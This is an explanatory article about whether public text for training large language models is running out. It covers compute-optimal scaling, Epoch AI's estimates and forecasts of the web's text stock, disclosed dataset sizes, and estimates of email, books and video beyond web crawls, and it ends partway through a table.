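# Training data beyond the public web, and whether AI can generate its own

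## What is training data, and why might it run out?

Training data is the material from which a machine-learning system learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is mostly text written by people, most of it from the public web. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training sets for notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that text on the web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. If both trends hold, demand will eventually exceed supply, and most of the debate is about when that will happen and how much it matters.

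### Tokens and the stages of training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens (1T) is about 750 billion words, or 7.5 million novels of ordinary length. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives a training set of 12.5T tokens, but the model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The same text would be more than 15T tokens with any of the other tokenizers the developers tried. A 20% gap between two developers' figures may therefore come only from their tokenizers.

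Most of the text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Web pages are useful for this because the text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Researchers track progress with the loss, an average across tokens that falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the correct ones.

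*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open models, shows how the later stages of training follow pretraining. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1T tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then trained on about 1.9T tokens of more carefully chosen material, with longer documents and more worked reasoning. After that came reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. The model attempts a task in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox where it can run code. A verifier, meaning anything that checks the result independently, scores the attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

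Pretraining needs finished text, while reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them. The stages after pretraining also use far fewer tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, another open family of models, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in everything after the middle stage, less than 1% as many. Worries about a shortage of text are therefore mostly about pretraining.

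### How much text a model of a given size needs

Until 2022, developers used extra computing power mainly to make models larger. In an influential 2020 analysis, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the computing power train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

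Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this balance was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the mix of size and text that gave the lowest loss for each amount of computing. Three ways of analysing the runs agreed closely that size and text should grow in about equal proportion. They attribute part of the disagreement to the 2020 study's use of one training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their prediction, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

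One of the three analyses fits a formula to the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on too little text. For Gopher, the penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text. For Chinchilla, the smaller model, they are 0.08 and 0.16, which gives it the lower total. Adding only parameters shrinks the middle term but not the last, which is the basic reason bigger models need more text.

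The best ratio in these experiments was about 20 tokens per parameter, and this is the compute-optimal rule. To see how much text it demands, one more fact is necessary. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and roughly four to work out the adjustments. Total computing C is thus about 6 × N × D. Under the rule N equals D/20, so C equals 6D²/20, and solving for the text gives

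D = √(20C / 6)

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each took 5×10^25 operations to train. For a run of that size, the formula gives about 13T tokens and a model of some 650 billion parameters. A run a thousand times larger, at 5×10^28 operations, needs about 400T tokens and a model of 20 trillion parameters. The amount of text grows only with the square root of computing, so a thousandfold rise in computing needs about 32 times as much text. But 400T tokens is on the scale of all usable public text, which Epoch AI puts very roughly at 300T tokens.

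The rule of thumb has held up well within the range of the original experiments, but it is less clear how far beyond that range it can be trusted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the 2022 paper's parameter counts could be read in three ways, which differ by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the formula to each reading and got a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter every time. Only certain distortions, such as a constant error in every count, would have made the best ratio change as the amount of computing grows.

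The extrapolation is the weaker point, because a run of 5×10^28 operations is nearly 90,000 times the size of Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues could test their prediction on only two large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, which used similar amounts of compute. They also saw signs that their fit overstates the best model size at high compute budgets. If so, the largest runs would need more text than the formula gives, so 400 trillion tokens is better read as an order of magnitude than as a forecast.

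### Why developers use more text than the rule gives

The rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. It ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which can be larger for a popular product. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a smaller model needs less compute every time anyone uses it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the compute for training and running together and minimises the total needed to reach a given quality. In its example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2T tokens for users over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. The longer training takes extra compute, but processing those 2T tokens takes 2.8×10^22 operations instead of 5.2×10^22, so total compute falls by 17%.

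Training a model on more than 20 tokens per parameter is now normal practice. It is called overtraining, although it does not make the model worse. The table compares Gopher and Chinchilla with Meta's Llama 3 and models from three 2026 reports: *K2-Horizon*, *DeepSeek-V4* and *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The DeepSeek and MiniMax models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the table counts only these active parameters.

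| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3T | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4T | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15T | 210 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33T | 670 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22T | 680 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32T | 2,500 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.8 billion | 29T | 3,000 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 22T | 5,800 |

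The ratios for the DeepSeek and MiniMax models are harder to interpret because these models use only some of their parameters for each token, while Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to models that use all of them. Counting all 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters gives a ratio of 21, almost exactly what the rule prescribes. The number of active parameters determines how much computing the model needs, but neither count is enough to tell how overtrained it is. The K2-Horizon models in the table don't have this ambiguity.

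Overtraining increases the demand for text by less than it increases the ratio of tokens to parameters. If computing power stays fixed, the amount of text grows with the square root of that ratio, because the model shrinks as the ratio rises. For example, K2-Horizon's developers trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 22T tokens, which is 34 times as many per parameter as the rule gives. A compute-optimal run with the same computing power would have trained a model of about 190 billion parameters on 3.8T tokens, so overtraining increased the amount of text nearly sixfold.

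Newer ways of using models also favour small models with long training. A developer may have a model produce many answers to each question in the hope that one is right, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that such models are better for this, since each extra answer takes less computation. Reinforcement learning also has a model produce large amounts of text as it works through its attempts. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, estimated that for this reason models may be 100 times overtrained. A run of 5×10^25 operations would then use 130T tokens instead of 13T. OpenAI and Google did not publish the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so outsiders, including Pope, cannot check his estimate against those models.

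### Four sources of data

Developers built the first large language models on public text, meaning web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code that anyone can access. Much of it comes from web crawls, which are collections of pages that a program gathers by following links. The main public crawl, Common Crawl, holds more than 250 billion pages.

A great deal of writing never appears on the public web. Private data consists of digital records that crawlers cannot reach, such as email, chat logs and company files. People produce it in ordinary life and work, usually without thinking that a model might train on it.

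Synthetic data is training text that a model writes or a program generates by rule. It is already a major source, and the K2-Horizon team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining.

Finally, an AI system can act and record what happens. For example, it can run a program and record the error message, or move a robot arm and record where a cup ends up. This kind of data is called experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on AI systems that take actions, describes a loop in which such systems produce new data by interacting with the world and then train on it. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will probably need to learn this way to know more about the real world than people do.

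Synthetic data and experience are hard to separate in practice. For example, when a model writes a proof and a proof checker accepts it, the model wrote the text, but a separate program checked that it was correct. What a model can learn from a result depends a good deal on whether something other than the model helped determine it.

### Three meanings of "running out"

People who say that data is running out may mean that no more text exists. Van Duijn and colleagues write that developers have used almost the entire internet for pretraining, though their source is a 2024 conference talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rather than a count. People could write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers could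 also keep making progress after the supply ended by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a shorter article also titled *Will we run out of data?*, use the Hoffmann formula to estimate how much this would help. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off.

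A different claim is that developers have run out of text they are allowed to use. Private messages exist in enormous quantity, but training on them would violate their writers' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Rival companies also hold many of these messages and have little reason to share them. A developer can run short in this sense even while the total amount of writing in the world grows, and a court ruling or licensing deal can quickly increase or reduce the amount of text it can use.

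The last possibility is that more text is available but no longer helps. The Hoffmann formula predicts diminishing returns. Going from 0.3T to 3T tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.12, while going from 30T to 300T lowers it by about 0.03. The real curve may be flatter still. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling across that range, but at the high end it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts. They trained only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, on 10,000 tokens per parameter, so the evidence for large models is limited. They found a more encouraging pattern when they compared the loss with scores on a wide set of knowledge and reasoning tests. The lower the loss already was, the more a further small drop improved the scores.

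## How much public text is there, and has it been used up?

The amount of text on the public web has only been estimated, and the best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, which bases them on a few quantities that researchers can measure. Villalobos and colleagues start with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They multiply the number of pages by the average amount of text per page, then convert the result into tokens.

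### Counting the indexed web

The number of pages is the hardest part to estimate. The researchers used Google's index as a stand-in for the whole indexed web and estimated its size from the number of search results for individual words. Suppose a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it. If the word is equally common in Google's index, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The researchers repeated this for 100 words, from very common to rare. Their estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

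Google's result counts are an unreliable basis for estimating the size of the web. For the same words, its programming interface reported about twice as many results as its ordinary search page. Villalobos and colleagues used the higher counts, which is the main reason they estimated a larger index than the 2016 study whose method they borrowed. They expect the size of Google's index to be within a factor of two to five of the true size of the indexed web.

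The other two quantities are easier. In Common Crawl, the average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the researchers settled on 7,000. (A whole page is 10 to 20 times larger, but most of that is formatting and scripts.) One token takes up about 4 bytes. The central values give

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published estimate, 510T, is higher because the researchers ran a simulation using a range of values for each quantity, and those ranges are lopsided. The 95% interval runs from 130T to 2,100T, and most of that spread comes from the page count.

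Common Crawl's pages come from only about 75 billion distinct addresses and hold about 130T tokens. The researchers used a different method for the whole web. They estimated from the statistics of large platforms that people uploaded between 180T and 500T tokens in 2024. They then scaled that amount to the number of internet users in every other year and added up the years. The total, 3,100T, includes everything behind logins, so it is an upper limit on the public stock.

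Public text is also spread unevenly across languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share applied to the indexed web, there would be about 7T tokens of Chinese before filtering, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. But such shares are very uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of the English share that range from 20% to 59%.

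It is also unclear how fast the stock grows. The researchers estimate that Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, although the number of internet users has risen every year. Old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones arrive, since 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also be keeping its index to a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages. This uncertainty makes little difference to the forecast. If the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, the top of the researchers' range, it would be about 2.5 times as large after ten years as it would otherwise have been, and demand for text has been growing by nearly that factor every year.

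### From raw text to the effective stock

Much of the indexed web is advertising, boilerplate and spam, and training on it does little good. Villalobos and colleagues looked at filtering experiments to find out how much is worth keeping. In one, researchers used ordinary filters to cut a part of Common Crawl to 20% of its original size, then got the best model by discarding half of what remained. Another pass through the best 10% seemed to help at least as much as training on the discarded text. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. FineWeb, a public web dataset, falls within that range. Its makers discarded about 85% of their tokens, according to a later Epoch AI analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024).

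The next adjustment raises the estimate, because a model can learn more from a text by going through it more than once, although each pass helps less than the one before. Villalobos and colleagues count this repetition as having two to five times as much text. With a middle value from each range, 20% of 510T is about 100T, and tripling that for repetition gives an effective stock of 300T. Their 90% interval for the effective stock is 100T to 1,000T.

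In the central case, the 300T figure represents about 100T distinct tokens of good text on the web, plus the benefit developers get from reusing them. For anyone who doubts the value of repetition, 100T is the better figure.

### When demand would catch up

In this forecast, the stock is exhausted when a single training run uses all of it. Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future training sets in two ways. First, they extended the historical trend, starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024. They fitted that trend to about 80 language models and estimated that training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0). Second, they projected how much computing power developers will have and calculated the compute-optimal amount of text from that. The two projections agree until about 2030, when limits on chips, electricity and money slow the second.

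They gave each projection equal weight and arrived at a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A rough calculation gives the same answer. Going from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens is a thirtyfold increase, which takes just under four years at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

The date is less uncertain than the stock because demand is growing so fast. By the same arithmetic, doubling the supply would postpone exhaustion by less than ten months, and if the true stock were 900T or 100T instead of 300T, the date would move by about 15 months. The growth rate matters more, and Epoch AI has published several estimates of it. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in April 2024 that training data was increasing by 200% a year, which means tripling. Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes says that training datasets for language models grow 3.7 times a year. At that rate,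 the thirtyfold increase would take about two and a half years.

The forecast also assumes compute-optimal training. Fivefold overtraining would take about 2.2 times as much text and bring the median date for running out forward a year, to 2027. Villalobos and colleagues modelled developers' costs and revenues, and found that overtraining by as much as 100 times could be most profitable under some assumptions. Overtraining by 100 times would take ten times as much text as compute-optimal training, and the stock would have run out in 2025.

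### Why the 2022 version gave an earlier date

The first version of the paper, from 2022, covered English text and images, with a separate estimate for high-quality text. Many of the more alarming claims about a shortage come from it. Villalobos and colleagues say it predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, although Fortune (2024) gave the date as 2026. The old numbers kept circulating for some time. In the week the Semafor article appeared, Stanford warned in its annual AI Index that companies could run out within months, while Epoch AI was already revising its estimate.

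Two findings account for most of the change. In 2022 the researchers assumed that good training text was about half filtered web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Curated material is scarce, so they counted only about 10T tokens of high-quality text. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments on repeating training data then raised it by another factor of two to five.

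Both findings concern pages that already existed in 2022. Researchers learned that more of them were useful and that each was useful for longer. The effective stock could grow again with better filtering or training, or shrink if experiments on larger models show that the useful share is smaller than 10% to 40%.

### Testing the forecast against disclosed datasets

The 2024 forecast is now old enough to check. Growth of 2.4 times a year from 10T tokens in 2024 implies 24T in 2025 and 58T in 2026. The table shows some of the largest training sets developers have disclosed since the forecast. The figures up to August 2025 are from Epoch AI's list, and the later ones are from publications on the individual models.

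| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15T |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18T |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30T |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36T |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23T |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17T |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25T |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33T |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | April 2026 | 20.7T |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30T |
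| Inkling | July 2026 | 45T |

For the first year the trend held almost exactly. Between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, the largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4 times, from 15T to 36T tokens. Then growth slowed. The only larger total in the table is for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* puts it at 45T tokens, but that includes images, audio and video as well as text. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model lists the amount of each as undisclosed, so the text alone may be less than Qwen3's total. Even if all 45T counted, the largest disclosed dataset would have grown only about 1.6 times a year since Llama 3 and would still be below the 58T that the trend implies.

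Epoch AI's list does contain one much larger number, 150T for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with no explanation. It was probably calculated from the computing power that went into the model, not by counting text. Dividing the list's figure for that computing power by six operations for each of the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives about 160T. Some of the computing power may have gone into reinforcement learning.

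Companies such as OpenAI and Google reveal little about their training sets, so the largest datasets may be much larger than any in the table. Disclosed totals can also overstate how much human text went into a model, because some include synthetic data and developers count a token again each time the model sees it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a mixture of web pages, code, PDF documents and large-scale synthetic data.

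A shortage of text is only one possible reason for the slowdown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a lack of chips and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems that need reasoning, which takes very little human text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning training started from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human text and led the model to generate trillions more. The report suggested that the growth of human-written datasets might therefore slow, and the disclosed figures now suggest that it has.

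If growth stays slow, the stock will last longer. Growth of 2.4 times a year from 45T in July 2026 would reach 300T in the autumn of 2028, close to the original median. Growth of 1.6 times a year would reach it in about 2030.

### Epoch AI's later estimates

Since 2024, Epoch AI has kept its estimate of the stock roughly constant, while its projected dates for using it up have moved slightly later. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published a few months after the revised paper, put the indexed web at about 500T tokens, some 30 times the largest training set known at the time. Training a compute-optimal model on all of it would take 900 times as much computing power, because the model would also have to be 30 times larger. Epoch AI calculated that developers would reach this "data wall" in about five years, around 2029. That calculation uses the raw stock, without the cuts for quality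 or the allowance for repetition, which roughly offset each other.

*AI in 2030*, the most recent estimate, puts the stock of public human text at 100T to 1,000T tokens and concludes that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. Epoch AI did not expect this to stop the growth of AI, since images, video and synthetic data could make up for the lack of text. More recently, its researchers seem to have been more concerned with other constraints. In Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, they asked in May 2026 whether a shortage of computing power was coming, and in August whether a lack of financing would limit it.

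### How much text one developer collected

All these estimates are made from outside, using averages and samples. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of an actual collection. It describes a model with 30T tokens of pretraining data, all of it public or licensed material written by people. Microsoft used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written pages from what it collected, so the dataset is a good test of how far a developer can get with human text alone.

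The web turned out to be at least as large as Epoch AI had estimated. Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion pages, according to a passage from the report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. This number of pages is at the top of Epoch AI's interval for the size of Google's index. After blocking adult sites, piracy and other unwanted material, Microsoft had 794 billion pages left. At Epoch AI's average of 7,000 bytes a page, these would hold about 1,400T tokens.

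Very little of this survived the later stages. Microsoft removed repeated headers and menus, exact copies, near copies, pages built from the same template, and documents that made the same points in different words. A post on the Finisky blog, also titled *MAI-Thinking-1*, reproduces the report's count of what was left:

| Type of text | Distinct tokens available | Tokens used in training | Average passes |
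|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4T | 16.4T | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2T | 4.7T | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3T | 1.6T | 5.3 |
| Books | 0.6T | 0.9T | 1.7 |
| PDF documents | 2.7T | 1.4T | 0.5 |
| Web text | 8.1T | 4.5T | 0.6 |
| Multilingual text | 8.1T | 0.5T | 0.06 |

Microsoft's collection contains about 29T distinct tokens, including code and books as well as web pages. Epoch AI's central estimate implies about 100T distinct tokens of usable text from the indexed web alone. With the same threefold allowance for repetition, Microsoft's collection would have an effective stock of just under 90T tokens, slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval. Training sets growing 2.4 times a year from 45T would reach that level in the spring of 2027.

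The comparison suggests that the useful part of the web may be nearer the low end of the estimates, because so much of the web is repetitive. It does not prove that Epoch AI's estimate is three times too high. Microsoft chose its filters for its own purposes and left out sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. It also removed documents that resembled others in meaning, a stricter test than many developers apply. Another developer could start with the same crawl and keep more.

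The table also shows that Microsoft had not used everything it kept. The pretraining run left out nearly half of the filtered web text, about half of the PDFs and more than 90% of the multilingual text. It went through other sources several times, including the mathematics more than five times on average, so its 30T tokens contained at most 17T distinct ones.

The pattern follows from Microsoft's goals for the model. When the company compared possible mixtures, coding counted for half the score, and mathematics and science for another 35%. More general web text would not have helped much with those goals. In one test, PDFs and web pages about mathematics and science improved the model's predictions of graduate-level physics, while general web text had almost no effect. For a developer with these priorities, mathematics was already scarce in 2026, while ordinary web pages were still plentiful.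 A company that wanted a model to write well in many languages would have a different shortage.

### What "peak data" meant

Two public figures had said the supply was running out well before these numbers came out. Ilya Sutskever told a machine-learning conference in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps increasing but there is only one internet, so pretraining as developers then practised it would end. In January 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, went further. He said that AI training had exhausted essentially all human knowledge during the previous year, and that models would have to write new training material and grade it themselves.

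Sutskever's version agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's estimates. Demand for text was growing far faster than the public web, so more crawling could not have closed the gap for long. The slowdown in disclosed datasets since April 2025 also fits his argument, although a chip shortage would have had the same effect.

Musk's version is wrong about quantity. The largest training sets developers had disclosed by then were under 20T tokens, a small fraction of the indexed web and less than Microsoft alone collected after strict filtering. The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to the best material. Microsoft found 0.3T distinct tokens of mathematics and 0.6T of books, and a large training run can get through both in a small part of its schedule. But Microsoft left 3.6T tokens of filtered web text unused a year and a half after Musk spoke.

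OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both men and disagrees, arguing that developers have used the text that was easiest to collect and that far more remains in private hands. OpenMined has a stake in the argument, because it is a nonprofit that develops ways to learn from data without copying it. Some public text has also been hard to collect. PDFs are harder to turn into clean text than ordinary web pages, but Microsoft got 2.7T distinct tokens from them, more than four times what it had from books.

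## How much text and video lies outside web crawls?

Even a complete crawl of the public web would miss most of what people write, including private data and the many books that exist only on paper. Researchers cannot sample this material the way they sample web pages, so they estimate how much exists by multiplying published figures, such as the number of messages people send in a day, by assumptions about length and storage. Most of these estimates could be several times too high or too low.

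### Text that crawlers miss

The blog Educating Silicon published a detailed inventory in May 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues made their own estimates for closed platforms and messaging the same year. The table gives the main items.

| Text | Tokens | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All books | 21T | Educating Silicon, 2024 | Google's 2010 count of 130 million titles, extended to 180 million, at 90,000 words each |
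| Private code | 20T | Educating Silicon, 2024 | 1 to 3 trillion lines ever written, at 10 tokens a line |
| Facebook posts | 140T | Educating Silicon, 2024 | 2 trillion posts in 2015, scaled up to 6 trillion, at 17.5 words each |
| Stored instant messages | 650T | Educating Silicon, 2024 | 100 billion messages a day, with 75% kept for three years |
| Stored email | 1,200T | Educating Silicon, 2024 | 11 billion genuine emails a day, kept for five years |
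| Closed content platforms | about 1,000T | Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Text on four large platforms, divided by their share of web traffic |
| Instant messages | about 1,000T | Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Meta's 100 billion messages a day in 2020, added up over several years |

Email and chat make up most of the total. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that they contain about 1,850T tokens, more than three times the central estimate for the indexed web before filtering. Its estimates for more specialised writing are much smaller, at about 1T tokens for academic articles, 0.2T for patents and 2.7T for US federal court documents.

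Books are a small source of text, but they could still make a difference because good long texts are scarce. Microsoft had only 0.6T distinct tokens of books for MAI-Thinking-1, and all the world's books would hold about 35 times as much. No single collection comes close to that total. Google has scanned about 40 million books, which hold 4.8T tokens, and the largest shadow libraries, which share pirated copies, have 31 million books. The estimate for all books may be too low. It uses the blog's figure of 90,000 words a book, which matches the average in one DeepMind dataset, but English books in another DeepMind dataset average 167,000 tokens. At that length, all books would hold 30T tokens.

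The figure for code is less certain. Educating Silicon estimated how much code people have ever written and assumed that most of it was private, because the largest public collection it listed held 0.78T tokens. Microsoft later gathered 7.4T distinct tokens of code from public and licensed sources. Either far more code is public than the blog assumed, or people have written more than it estimated.

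Two methods give similar estimates of the amount of text on Facebook. Educating Silicon started from the company's own count of searchable posts. Villalobos and colleagues started from users' habits, about one post and five comments a month for each of 3 billion people, and got 100T tokens over ten years. Their extrapolation from Facebook to all closed platforms is much less reliable, because it assumes that a platform's share of text equals its share of web traffic. The total is 3,000T tokens when they start from Facebook but 140T when they start from Reddit. They average four such results to get 760T, which they round to a quadrillion (1,000T).

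Both estimates for messages assume an average of just under six words per message and about 100 billion messages a day. But Villalobos and colleagues convert 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when their usual ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. Correcting this raises their yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion, so a stock of 1,000 trillion would be four years of messages instead of six. They also note that there is little evidence on how good chat is as training text. A six-word message contains very little context for a model to learn from.

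Neither inventory has a figure for company documents. Educating Silicon left them out because people write far more emails than documents and because there is hardly any data on them. Leaving them out makes sense when counting tokens, but a technical manual or an engineering report is probably worth much more per token than an email.

### Estimating email from daily volume

Email is the largest item in the blog's inventory, and several of the steps behind it are guesses.

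| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count the emails people receive each day | 350 billion | A figure that many websites repeat without a clear source |
| Remove spam | 45 billion | The high end of estimates that run from 50% to 85% |
| Remove extra copies of emails with several recipients | 11 billion | A guess that 75% are extra copies |
| Multiply by 50 words an email | 0.5 trillion words a day | The author's own inbox and public collections such as Enron's |
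| Multiply by five years | 900 trillion words | A guess about how long people keep email |
| Convert to tokens | 1,200T tokens | 0.75 words per token |

Removing 85% of 350 billion would leave about 52 billion, so the second step's result is slightly low. The assumed spam rate affects the total much more. If only half of all email were spam, the same steps would give about 5,300T tokens. The total is also proportional to the number of years people keep their email, and some have kept theirs for two decades.

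Villalobos and colleagues assume instead that 10% of roughly 100 trillion emails a year are unique, which gives 625T tokens. That is about half of Educating Silicon's estimate, which covers five years of email rather than one. Five years at Villalobos and colleagues' rate would come to about 3,100T. The two calculations together suggest that stored email holds between one and several quadrillion tokens. Educating Silicon estimates that Gmail alone has about 400T, although privacy would probably keep Google from training on it.

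### Speech on YouTube

Transcribed speech is another source of text, and YouTube is an obvious place to find it. The number of YouTube videos is also better measured than most quantities in this inventory. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had a program try random YouTube addresses. TechSpot reports that it found just over 10,000 videos, with about 1.87 billion failures for each success. There are about 18 billion billion possible addresses, so this rate implies about 10 billion public videos. The researchers later raised the figure using a slightly different method, described in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), and by 2024 they estimated 14.7 billion.

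Educating Silicon turns this count into words:

14.7 billion videos × 25% useful × 615 seconds ÷ 60 × 140 words a minute ≈ 5.3 trillion words

The blog's estimate is 5.2 trillion words, or about 7T tokens. The number of videos and their average length come from the random sample. The speaking rate is a fairly safe assumption, since people usually speak 100 to 160 words a minute. The 25% is a guess. In the sample, 54% of videos had speech in the first minute, and 18% showed someone talking to the camera. Using 18% gives about 5T tokens and using 54% gives about 15T, which is no more than Llama 3's training set. The true figure could be somewhat higher if videos with a lot of talking, such as lectures and interviews, are longer than average.

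YouTube has grown since then, but mostly in short videos. The research firm Omdia counted 29 billion videos in December 2025, twice the 2024 figure, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). Yet Omdia puts their total running time at 280,000 years, or 8.8 trillion seconds, slightly less than the 9.0 trillion implied by the earlier count and average length. The total running time must have grown, so some of the difference must come from the two teams' methods. IBC adds that more than 90% of new uploads are Shorts, which last three minutes at most. The doubling in the number of videos therefore doesn't justify doubling the estimate for speech.

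Other recordings add little. Educating Silicon estimates 4.9T tokens of speech on TikTok, 0.75T in podcasts, 0.6T in radio archives and 0.07T in television archives. The blog also estimates that people worldwide speak about 115 trillion words a day, or about 150T tokens. That is more than all the good text on the indexed web, but almost none of this speech is recorded.

### Counting video as video

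A video's transcript leaves out its images. To include them, Villalobos and colleagues converted video into an equivalent amount of text and estimated that the whole web contains 1,350T tokens, 2.6 times their estimate for the text of the indexed web.

They started with YouTube's statement that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, which comes to about a trillion seconds a year. They assumed ten years of uploads at that rate and treated each second as one image. They counted each image as equivalent to 30 tokens of text, a middle value between one study's minimum of 3 and the hundreds often used by programs that prepare images for models. They then divided YouTube's total by its 7% share of internet traffic to estimate the video on all sites.

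These inputs do not produce the published total of 1,350T tokens. Ten years of uploads at 30 tokens a second would be about 280T tokens for YouTube and 4,050T for the web. The published total matches a rate of 10 tokens a second. But even a correct calculation would depend mainly on this rate, which is a choice rather than a property of the video.

An image encoder, the program that prepares pictures for a model, divides each frame into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a token. The designer chooses how fine the grid is and how many frames to use. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, a Meta study (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), used about 576 tokens per frame and one frame every five seconds. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used smaller frames but took one every second, and the version of its model that works directly on pixels turns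 each frame into 256 tokens. The table applies these choices to Omdia's figure of 8.8 trillion seconds of YouTube video.

| Way of counting | Tokens per second | YouTube's total |
|---|---|---|
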